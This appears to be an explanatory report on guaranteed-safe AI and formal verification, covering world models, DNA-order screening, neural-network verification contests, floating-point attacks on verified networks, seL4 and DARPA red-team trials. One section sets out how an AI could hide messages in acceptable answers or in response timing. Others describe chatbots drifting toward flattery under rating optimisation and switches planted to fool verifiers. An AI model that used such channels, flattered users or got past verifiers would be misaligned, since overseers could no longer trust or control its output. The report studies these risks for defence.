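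They propose safety checks on devices throughout society. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, computer chips would run only certified programs, and DNA machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. Each device would contain a "provable contract", a set of rules built into secure hardware, which would check every action before the device carried it out. Higher-level contracts would govern how people could change the rules, for example by a vote.

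Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which he and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers. Another program converted the network's method into Python code, and they then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programming, that the code adds all numbers correctly. Addition has a one-line specification and needs no world model, so the example doesn't test the two hardest parts of the proposal, writing the specification and building the world model.

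Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which is somewhat more cautious. It presents Guaranteed Safe AI as one part of a portfolio that also includes testing, and it accepts a proven limit on risk as well as a proof that harm is impossible. The paper argues in its abstract that the approach is necessary and the main alternatives inadequate, but says in its conclusion only that the approach "may be necessary". It also describes an alternative that doesn't need a separate world model, in which an understandable program is extracted from a neural network and proved safe.

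The claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control is nearly true by definition if "guaranteed" means "proved". To conclude that people must have proofs, Tegmark and Omohundro also need to show that a system without one will fail. Their argument from Gödel's completeness theorem doesn't show this, as an earlier section explained. A proof also doesn't remove every weakness. A drone might have a proof that it never leaves its permitted area according to its navigation system, but an attacker could still lead it out of that area with false satellite signals. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to sensors and chips, and have devices erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. That protects against more attacks, but each extension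 depends on another model of how the hardware behaves.

### Proofs about a model and facts about the world

The earlier objection that proofs concern only simplified models of the world comes from an essay by Andrew Dickson that Ammann quotes. Dickson's example is the spacecraft that carried the rover Perseverance to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its landing software was free of certain bugs, but no proof that the spacecraft would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail on the way down.

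Ammann replies that the model only has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can happen. The grid model allows demand to jump from 90 to 110 MW in a second, which never happens on a real grid. This is harmless, because a plan that works in every case the model allows also works in every case that can happen. This also answers Dickson's objection that a proof would need impractically detailed data about the starting state of the world. An operator doesn't have to know which kettles are on, only that total demand is within the range.

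A simplified model can therefore still support a true guarantee about the world, but it is difficult to find a range wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Suppose cautious forecasters widen the range for demand to 70–130 MW and the range for wind to 0–40 MW. The gas plant and battery must then cover anything from 30 to 130 MW, a spread of 100 MW, but the battery can handle a spread of only 50 MW. Every setting of the gas plant fails, so the verifier rejects plans that would work on any ordinary day. A comment under *A list of core AI safety problems*, a post about an earlier version of these ideas, makes the same concession that a bound on probability can be sound but too loose to justify confidence.

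Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, calls the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". This seems too harsh for the grid, since operators have long records of demand and wind, but nobody has comparable records for most of what a general-purpose AI might affect. Ammann's own example of a successful simplification falls short of a guarantee. Engineers at Google DeepMind built a table-tennis robot and modelled the soft rubber of its bat as three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that nobody has certified how inaccurate this model can be. An occasional error loses the robot a point, but a safety guarantee has to hold even in the cases where the model is wrong.

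Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* raises two more objections. One is that even a small language model has a few billion weights, the numbers inside its neural network, which is far too many for verification tools. Omohundro agrees, in a comment under Ammann's post, that verifying the large networks behind today's chatbots is unlikely to be practical. This objection doesn't apply to the gate, which checks the AI's proposals instead of its weights.

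The other objection is that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on listing the dangers and asking directly why each one would or wouldn't occur. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least writes them down. This helps because a regulator can challenge a stated assumption, such as "demand stays below 110 MW", though the assumption may still be false.

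Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI is dangerous, the world can't be too complicated to model, because a dangerous AI must itself predict the world well enough to carry out elaborate plans. But the AI needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the gate might approve. The AI's understanding may also be in a form that people can't inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that models of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity.

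No proof can establish that the world model leaves nothing out, which is why the proposal includes a monitor. The proof establishes that the plan works within the stated ranges, and the monitor checks whether the grid is still within them. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring but goes too far in saying it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only within those ranges. The grid's safety then also depends on the monitor measuring the right quantities, its sensors giving accurate readings, and the backup acting before the damage is done.

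Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine they are using is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures, which can tie a proof to a particular system and reveal later changes. A signature can't show that a factory wired a chip correctly, and Ammann accepts that people must also be able to trust the hardware. This may be manageable for an electricity company that buys and inspects its own equipment, but someone who uses an AI over the internet would have to rely on inspectors where the system runs.

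### Safety in an open world

Ammann also quotes a broader objection from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich. He argues that proving safety in an open world, where new kinds of things can always turn up, would require "perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification". The verifier would need an exact measure of the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge.

Ammann proposes defining safety for each application rather than in general. People would specify which states the system may enter and which it must avoid, and would state its task separately. The specification for the grid, for example, would not need to define human happiness. Dalrymple and colleagues add that it is often easier to specify a whole system than its parts. Engineers can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show one. AI tools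 could help by searching for situations that a draft specification permits but people would not.

A narrow specification is a good answer to the objection that a guarantee needs a complete theory of human values. It is only a partial answer to Dietterich, because it can still fail for reasons that nobody put in the world model. Suppose thousands of people install the same app, which tells their electric cars to start charging at midnight. Demand rises to 150 MW, which nobody could have predicted from earlier records. The world model was wrong, even though the specification "supply equals demand" was clear. The operators could prevent this by limiting how fast cars may charge, which would make the grid a less open world.

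Narrow specifications therefore work best where people control what can enter the system or understand it well. Ammann likewise says the approach suits fields where the science is solid and tiny differences don't grow into large ones, as they do in chaotic systems. Some doubt that it will extend far beyond such fields. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a post explaining Dalrymple's version of the proposal, finds it implausible that anyone could build and run even a robot factory with a proof of its safety.

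Ammann hopes to achieve breadth by using the same workflow to produce many narrow systems, each with its own guarantee. But these guarantees don't automatically cover how the systems interact. If one verified system sets electricity prices every minute and another charges cars whenever electricity is cheap, a price cut could make every car start charging at once, and the resulting price rise could make them all stop. The grid may swing between shortage and surplus even though each system meets its specification. To rule this out, each system's world model has to allow for anything the other might do.

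### Messages hidden in a correct answer

A plan can meet its specification and still carry a hidden message. Hiding messages this way is called steganography. The gate on the grid accepts any setting from 75 to 85 MW. If the AI can choose to the nearest hundredth of a megawatt, it has 1,001 acceptable settings, and its choice among them can carry about 10 bits of information. Over 24 hourly plans that makes 240 bits, enough for a 30-character message each day. An AI could use these messages to send instructions to another AI or to influence an engineer who reads the plans.

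Ammann's remedy is to require a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The grid's operators could ask for the safe plan that burns the least gas, which is 75.00 MW. The AI can then give only this answer or none, so it controls at most one bit. Where requiring a unique answer is too strict, Ammann suggests limiting the number of possible answers. If the setting must be a multiple of 5 MW, the AI can answer 75, 80 or 85 MW or give no answer, so it controls at most two bits.

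This is a strong reply to the problem of hidden messages, because nobody has to recognise the message. But a thousand one-bit answers can carry a thousand bits. A commenter under Ammann's post also points out that an AI might signal through the time or energy it takes to answer. An AI that can choose among 1,024 different delays can send another 10 bits with each answer, unless the gate releases every answer on a fixed schedule.

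A unique answer can also be harmful. If the operators forget to specify that the hospital must keep its power, the cheapest plan may cut it off. The proof of uniqueness then guarantees that the AI can't offer a better plan. Uniqueness shifts influence from the AI to the people who write the specification, who may make mistakes.

The greater limitation is that few tasks have only one right answer. Programmers can write the same program in many ways. Requiring the shortest version would narrow the choice, but proving that no shorter one exists is usually much harder than writing a good program. Nobody could define the single best form of a letter, a lesson or a new kind of engine. Another commenter asks Ammann what share of economically valuable work would fit the requirement, and the post gives no estimate.

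### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order DNA made to a sequence of their choice, and some own machines that make it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose allowing each sequence to be made only after an AI verifies that its risk of harmful applications is below a conservative limit. The AI would use a world model of how molecular structures cause disease.

Dickson doesn't expect anyone to build a provably safe DNA machine, and believes the only way to predict how dangerous a virus is would be to simulate an entire human body at the level of molecules. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the idea would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Much of the DNA and RNA in the human body is still poorly understood, and working out what a new molecule does to the body would take quantum chemistry on an enormous scale. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves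 note that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

Ammann replies that the verifier would need to simulate a body to predict how often a patient will cough, but not to show that a virus can't infect anybody. A virus has to get into a cell before it can multiply, so the verifier could pair each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells and calculate whether the pair could let the virus in. The calculation covers only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, the verifier would have 90,000 pairs to check. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus can't infect people.

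This is a sound overapproximation, because it treats every virus that could enter a cell as dangerous. It would also block harmless and useful sequences. Many gene therapies use modified viruses to carry a healthy gene into a patient's cells, so they would fail the test. Ammann acknowledges this and adds that many useful drugs bind to proteins on cells.

Ammann's solution is to find an antibody that neutralises each potential threat, and to refuse only those sequences for which no antibody exists. Clinics could make the antibodies on the spot, and a monitoring system would look for the threats in environmental samples. Ammann says this is too hard with current technology. It would also be a different kind of guarantee, because the original test approves only viruses that can't infect anyone. This version could approve a virus that infects people, so safety would depend on someone noticing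 the outbreak and treating patients in time.

The test would also miss some harms. A gene for a poison doesn't need to get into cells as a virus does, and a virus that destroys wheat may be unable to infect people. Both could pass even if the proof had no errors, because the specification doesn't cover them. Even for human viruses, the world model has to include every way into a cell. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell's surface, so a model that considered only pairs of proteins would miss that route. The model also has to account for differences in surface proteins from person to person. And the calculation for each pair must never miss a real danger. A program that predicted these interactions correctly 99.9% of the time would be very useful to biologists, but it would not provide a proof, because a single missed interaction could be enough for a virus to infect people.

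Ammann's test refutes the claim that a proof would require simulating a whole body. It replaces that impossible calculation with one that is not impossible but still far beyond current methods. The test also covers only whether a virus can infect human cells, which is a narrower question than whether a sequence is safe.

In the comments, Omohundro narrows the question further. A biosafety board would keep a list of approved sequences, and the machine would come with a proof that it can't make anything else. Omohundro writes that the 2023 paper never proposed to determine automatically which sequences are safe. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which AI systems for biochemical design produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans".

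The list is by far the most practical of the three ideas. Comparing a sequence with a list is easy, so the proof mainly has to show that nobody can bypass the comparison, even with physical access to the machine. But the list would slow research. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of just 100 letters, so any list leaves out almost all of them, and scientists would have to wait for the board whenever they needed a new one. The board's experts would still decide what is safe, and they could make mistakes that no theorem would rule out.

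### Chatbots and the people who use them

The objections are strongest for systems that talk to people. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the specification "never give harmful advice" and find problems with every way of making it precise. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world. A rule against advice the AI believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure, such as users' ratings, may match harm well until the AI starts to optimise for it. Flattery may then score better than honesty.

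They do offer a definition of harm as a starting point. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a chatbot recommends a painkiller to someone with a headache, who turns out to be allergic to it and ends up in hospital. If the default is that the headache passes by itself, the advice caused harm if the person would have stayed at home after different advice, but not if they would have taken the pill anyway. To apply the definition in advance, the world model must contain the allergy and predict what the person would do after each possible answer. People must also agree on the default, because if it were the best treatment available, a chatbot that failed to mention that treatment would cause harm too.

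A world model can allow for everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues call this nondeterminism, and it works well for some physical tasks. Suppose pedestrians can move at up to 3 metres per second and a delivery robot needs 2 seconds to stop. The robot is safe if it always leaves 6 metres for their movement, plus its own stopping distance. But if the model allows for everything a chatbot's users might do with its answers, that includes terrible things, and the verifier would have to reject every answer.

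Ammann concedes that the approach is less suitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. It is also less suitable wherever the outcome depends on the choices of particular people, as in a conversation, which involves only one person. Individual choices average out on an electricity grid, because although nobody knows when one household will boil a kettle, the total demand from a million households is fairly steady.

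This leaves a gap in the proposal. Ammann says that Guaranteed Safe AI is meant for systems so capable that interacting with them directly may be dangerous, partly because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter under the same post asks what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. Another suggests assuming that people are safe from manipulation as long as they receive fewer than some number of bits from the AI, but nobody knows the number. It probably also depends on the person and on what the bits mean, since a single "yes" could start a war if the question was whether the enemy is about to attack.

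The proposal therefore deals with manipulation mostly through containment. People would give the AI a formal problem and receive a verified solution, without ever chatting with it. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed tasks when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of near-future AI in general when asked why it matters. For a grid, the same assumptions can support both answers, because the task is closed and a failure would be serious. In the reply, Ammann gives up the guarantee for an AI that advises people in ordinary language.

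## Experiments: what has been proved about neural networks

Guaranteed Safe AI puts a gate around an AI because the networks behind today's chatbots are too large to verify. Many smaller networks can be verified, and researchers have proved thousands of statements about them. Nearly all of these proofs show that, for every input in a stated range, the network's output stays within stated limits.

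### How a verifier bounds a network's output

Suppose a tiny network sets a robot's speed from a sensor reading *x* between 0 and 3. The network has two ReLU units, which replace a negative total with zero. Their totals are *x* and *x* − 1, and the speed is the first unit's output minus the second's. The specification is that the speed never exceeds 2. Readings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give speeds of 0, 1, 1 and 1, but these four tests don't cover a reading of 1.5.

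Interval bound propagation, the simplest method of proof, passes the whole range through the network one layer at a time. The first unit's output is between 0 and 3, and the second's is between 0 and 2, so the speed is between 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification. The speed cannot reach 3, because *x* would have to be 3 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second.

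Better verifiers take into account that both units receive the same *x*. They enclose each unit's output between two straight lines. The first unit's output is *x*. The second unit's output is never below *x* − 1 and, in this range, never above 2*x*/3. The speed is therefore at most *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1 and at least *x* − 2*x*/3 = *x*/3, which is never negative. This proves the specification for every reading, and in this case the limits of 0 and 1 are exact.

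The choice of lines affects how tight a bound the verifier can prove. The line at 0 is also a valid lower bound on the second unit's output, but with it the verifier can show only that the speed is at most 3. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its lines automatically to tighten its bounds. It won the 2026 contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Other tools use zonotopes, boxes with slanted sides whose descriptions record which values depend on the same input. These descriptions grow from layer to layer, and Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that tools drop some detail to stay fast.

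If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, one with an uncertain unit on and the other with it off. With enough splits, it can settle any question of this kind about a ReLU network. But each split can double the number of cases, so the verifier can still run out of time on the NP-complete problem described earlier.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores each of five possible instructions, such as a left turn. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score.

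In 2017 Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem, and three tools solved all 186. They proved that the property holds in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47, which are inputs for which the network violates the property.

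Each of the 139 proofs covers a single decision, so none of them shows that two aircraft won't collide. That also depends on how the aircraft move afterwards and on the network's later advice. Proving that they won't collide requires closed-loop verification, which covers the network together with a model of whatever it controls. Some of the competing tools can do this, but the competition's ACAS Xu problems don't require it.

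### Larger networks and harder properties

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and in 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on six of the sets.

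| Networks | Parameters in each | Specification | Proved | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice follows simple rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to pixels don't alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to pixels don't alter the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Power-grid planners | 4,000–680,000 | Plans break physical limits by no more than a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
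| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't alter its class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone settles into a steady state | 68 | 12 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many as the transformers, yet the winner proved all 18 VGG-16 properties and left 77 of the 200 transformer properties unresolved. Difficulty depends more on how many units could be either on or off within the input range. If the range is narrow, most units stay in one state and the network is almost a linear formula. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also contain operations that are harder than ReLU to enclose between straight lines. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had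 also removed those that a simple method could easily solve.

Developers can make verification easier by training a network for it, but this can lower the network's accuracy. One set of problems uses networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network labels 83.5% of the photographs correctly. For 66.0% of all the photographs, α,β-CROWN can prove that the label stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the full brightness range. When the same design was trained for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

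The power-grid problems have a more practical specification. Each network predicts an efficient way to run a grid, and the verifier checks that the plan nearly satisfies limits such as the maximum flow on a transmission line. Engineers already know these limits, so nobody had to invent a definition of safety. The winner settled 68 of the 69 problems. But the proofs cover only small changes to known patterns of demand, and Ladner and colleagues point out that these changes don't exactly follow physical laws.

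The specification for the sentence classifiers is much less satisfactory. One classifier recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which is the classifier's input. To build a specification, researchers reworded a sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The verifier checks that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the same class.

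A proof about the box doesn't cover a rewording that falls outside it, and nobody verified the language model that turns sentences into numbers. The 662 counterexamples are hard to interpret because each is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that the language model would turn into that point. Although the verifier answered all 1,080 questions, it is still unclear how often the classifiers would misread a real user.

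### Verdicts that nobody can check

Some results that the competition scores as proofs are not proofs. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If it can't, the other tool's claim of a proof counts as correct. SobolBox, one of the smaller entrants, tests many inputs and searches for extreme outputs, a method that its developer describes as unsound. It still earned full marks on a set of 60 problems, including 59 that were scored as proofs.

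Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The proofs may be correct, but the competition couldn't easily have exposed a mistake, because the α,β-CROWN team had removed most problems with known counterexamples when it put the set together. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

Other sets of problems have known answers or hidden counterexamples. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool had 955 such failures because of a last-minute bug, another had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one.

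The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. AI can evidently write a good verifier, but nobody has proved that Vibecheck is correct. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require each tool to produce a certificate that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust only the checking program, as with the Lean proofs described earlier.

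### Attempts on language models

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to show that the next word GPT-2 predicts stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. It reports success for 20 of 50 samples when the changes are at most 0.002.

The method multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some of its certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, a search for counterexamples found no mistakes in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. Those checks used only 150 different samples, so if the true error rate were 2%, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes. The evidence is useful, but a factor chosen because it worked in tests can't provide a safety guarantee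 as defined at the start of this report.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) obtained sound bounds by verifying one layer of GPT-2 at a time. Researchers often explain a language model by training a simpler network to imitate one of its layers, with units that correspond to recognisable concepts. Ladner and Althoff bounded how far the imitation can differ from the real layer when somebody replaces words with synonyms, but they didn't study the model's answers. Retraining the imitation of the sixth layer with verification in mind reduced the bound by about 90%.

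The bounds for separate layers don't yet combine into a proof about GPT-2. For that, every possible output of one layer must lie within the range covered by the next layer's proof. Ladner and Althoff instead based each range on samples of the layer's activity, and at the sixth layer the range was about five times too small. They state that current verifiers do not scale to the full model. Models now in use can have thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-2.

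### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

A verifier with no information about how a network works has to treat all its units alike. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) examined whether understanding the network could shorten the proof. They proved a lower bound on the accuracy of a very small, one-layer transformer trained to pick the largest number in a short list.

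The obvious proof is to run the network on every list and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but takes 16.8 million runs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. If we know that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies that number to its output, we can check these two steps separately. We can check the first by comparing numbers two at a time, which involves only 4,096 pairs.

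The shorter proof gives a weaker result because the network doesn't follow the simple description exactly. It also pays a little attention to the other numbers, and the bound has to cover the most damage this could do. Gross and colleagues found a trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, and a more faithful understanding of the network improved the trade-off. They could shorten the part of the proof about attention, but they couldn't shorten the part about copying by much.

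The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was what they call structureless errors, small deviations with no pattern that a proof could use. A thousand deviations of 0.001, each equally likely to be positive or negative, would typically add up to about 0.03. A proof must allow for the case where they all have the same sign and add up to 1. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens, but such estimates would not be guarantees.

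Later work has not overcome this obstacle for large models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation also gave tighter bounds for networks that had learned a type of algebra, without lengthening the proofs. But people had to write each proof by hand. To automate the work, the paper uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one list of features. The paper gives a general recipe for turning that description into a proof.

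In the recipe, each layer can magnify the error it receives and then adds an error of its own. If every layer doubled the error and added 0.01, the total after 12 layers would be about 41. In its main experiments, the paper obtained useful bounds for some individual layers of a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, but none for the whole model.

Even a tight bound on accuracy would be a limited safety guarantee. A model that is right on 99% of a stated set of inputs may fail every time on the other 1%, and an attacker can choose those inputs.

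### Controllers that come with certificates

For control tasks, researchers can train a network and its certificate together. The certificate is often a second network that gives every state a score, like the supermartingale for the cart near an edge. A verifier checks whether the scores satisfy the required rules in every state. If it finds states where they don't, the researchers add those states to the training data and try again.

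*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to systems that must reach a target without entering a forbidden region. The score starts at 1 or less, is at least some number λ throughout the forbidden region, and falls on average at every step until the system reaches the target. If λ is 20, the chance of entering the forbidden region is at most one in 20.

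Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a simulated journey through nine rooms with random disturbances. Training one controller network and one certificate network for the whole journey is hard, so they trained a pair for each leg and combined the guarantees. The risks add up across legs, so five legs with a 95% guarantee each give only 77% for the journey. They therefore proved that the same certificates justify a stronger bound on each leg than researchers had previously shown.

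These results are closer to safety guarantees than a proof about how a network labels a photograph, because they cover what happens after the network acts. The competition includes two such sets of problems. In one, the certificates must work in every state within fixed limits, and half of the 12 certificates were wrong. The verifiers could find the faults before anyone relied on the certificates because the networks have only a few thousand parameters.

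The guarantees depend on a world model, as in the proposals in the previous section. Žikelić and colleagues assume that the equations of motion and the probabilities of the disturbances are known. In the competition's drone problems, the world model is itself a small neural network trained to imitate a drone's movements. The 68 proofs hold for this model, but a real drone may move differently.

### When the running network differs from the verified one

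Verifiers usually assume that a network computes with exact numbers, but computers round them. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit this difference. They took a trained network that a verifier had declared robust and found inputs that disproved the verifier's claim. They also constructed networks that made a second kind of verifier give wrong results.

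More careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this isn't enough, because the verified formula can still behave differently from the program that runs. In the common 32-bit format, a computer can't store 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. Calculating 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right therefore gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1, and so does using the more precise 64-bit format.

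Szász and colleagues hid sums like this in a network that reads handwritten digits, and used the result as a switch. The network's accuracy was 98.11% with the switch off and 0.11% with it on. In one version, changing from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers turned the switch on. In another, processing images one by one instead of ten at once turned it on, even with the same software and graphics chip, because the order of the additions changed.

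Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to eight verifiers whose developers had described them as sound. All eight detected the switch that depended on the number of images, but missed the one that depended on precision and another that responds to rare orders of addition. That last switch never turned on in the eight computing environments they tried, but this doesn't guarantee that it would stay off in another.

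Somebody has to plant such a switch, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary verified networks are about to fail. It matters most when the network comes from a supplier, or an AI, that has something to hide. As a partial remedy, Szász and colleagues point to hardware that always adds numbers in the same order and with the same precision. A verifier can then follow that order exactly, and its bounds will hold for the running network. This is feasible for a controller on one type of chip, but much harder for an online AI service that runs on many machines and processes requests in batches of varying size.

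### Scale and specification

A faster verifier could settle the 77 open questions about vision transformers, but the answers still wouldn't show whether the networks label images correctly. The specification for an image classifier requires only that small changes to a photograph don't alter its label, so a network that labels everything "cat" meets it.

Language models have both problems, and each needs a different solution. "The model never prints this password" is a precise specification, since a program can compare the output with the password. But nobody can prove it about a large chatbot's network, because current verifiers can't handle networks that large. Scale is the only obstacle here, and a gate that blocks the password removes the need to verify the network.

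By contrast, the claim "this model will not cause harm" covers every conversation, so a verifier cannot just push a small range of inputs through the network. As the previous section explained, nobody has a precise definition of harmful advice or a world model that includes the people who read it. Even a verifier of unlimited speed would have nothing to check until somebody wrote both down.

Interpretability might supply some of the terms that specifications lack. If one feature reliably stood for "growing a dangerous microbe", a specification could require the model to refuse whenever that feature was active. Ladner and Althoff's results show how far off this is. In their example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for dangerous microbes, but after a synonym is substituted, the strongest features concern workplace culture. In the sixth layer of GPT-2, they could prove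 that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive such changes, even after retraining the imitation. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, which predicts a different next word in 21% of cases when one word is replaced with a synonym.

The prospects for proof are better where engineers already have a specification. A transmission line has the same maximum load whether a person or a neural network plans the power flow, and that limit does not change as the neural network grows. For such tasks, faster verifiers and neural networks trained to be easier to verify would directly extend what people can prove.

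## The field record of formally verified software

Engineers finished a machine-checked proof of a working operating-system kernel in 2009, and researchers have since attacked, tested and modified several verified programs. They have found very few faults in the code that the proofs cover. Most of the faults they found were in the specification, the verification tools or the surrounding unverified code.

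### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can compromise the whole system. The kernel seL4 does only a few essential jobs, such as dividing memory among programs and passing messages between them. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe how they verified seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of C code.

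The central theorem is that the kernel's C code never does anything its abstract specification doesn't allow. The proof first shows that a detailed design obeys the specification, then that the C code follows the design. Finding and proving invariants took 80% of the effort in the first step.

A later proof shows that the machine code does the same as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, which translates C into machine code. Other later proofs start from the specification and show that, in a correctly configured system, a program cannot change or learn another program's data without permission.

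The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works. They also assume that the start-up code, a few assembly-language routines and the handling of the processor's caches are correct. The seL4 website describes these parts as thoroughly reviewed by hand. Each proof applies only to certain processors. In 2014 the version for Intel chips had no proof. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the machine-code proof for two processor families, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V.

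Writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20, including nine spent on general tools. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it, calculated that the first 200,000 lines of proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of C. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team using their methods could build and verify a similar kernel in eight person-years, twice the usual estimate for building one without a proof.

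Student projects and work on the Intel version had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification then exposed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the design or missed updates. The comparison is a little unfair to testing, since the first 16 turned up in ordinary use, not a systematic search.

seL4 also provides rare evidence about how long a guarantee can last in software that keeps changing. Klein and colleagues kept the proofs up to date for almost a decade, with an automatic check after every change to show which parts of the proof had failed. Local optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. One small new feature took a day to build and about a week to verify. But when the team added interrupts and a new way of managing memory, several person-months of programming led to between 1.5 and 2 person-years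 of new proof. The guarantee lasted because people kept paying to renew it.

### Red-team trials on a quadcopter and a helicopter

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested whether proofs could keep out attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme rebuilt the software of several vehicles and hired a "red team" of professional hackers to break into them. The red team had the source code, all the design documents and six weeks for each attempt.

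At the start, the red team took over an ordinary quadcopter in flight. They made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. Over the next 16 months, researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the new software never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, discards every message that lacks valid authentication, and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The red team tried again and could not get in.

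The second trial was harder because the attackers began inside the system. The researchers added a computer running seL4, which kept two sets of programs apart. One set included the verified software that communicated with the ground, and the other consisted of unverified camera software and Linux, an ordinary operating system. The red team received full administrator rights over the Linux side and attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera software, but the aircraft kept flying normally.

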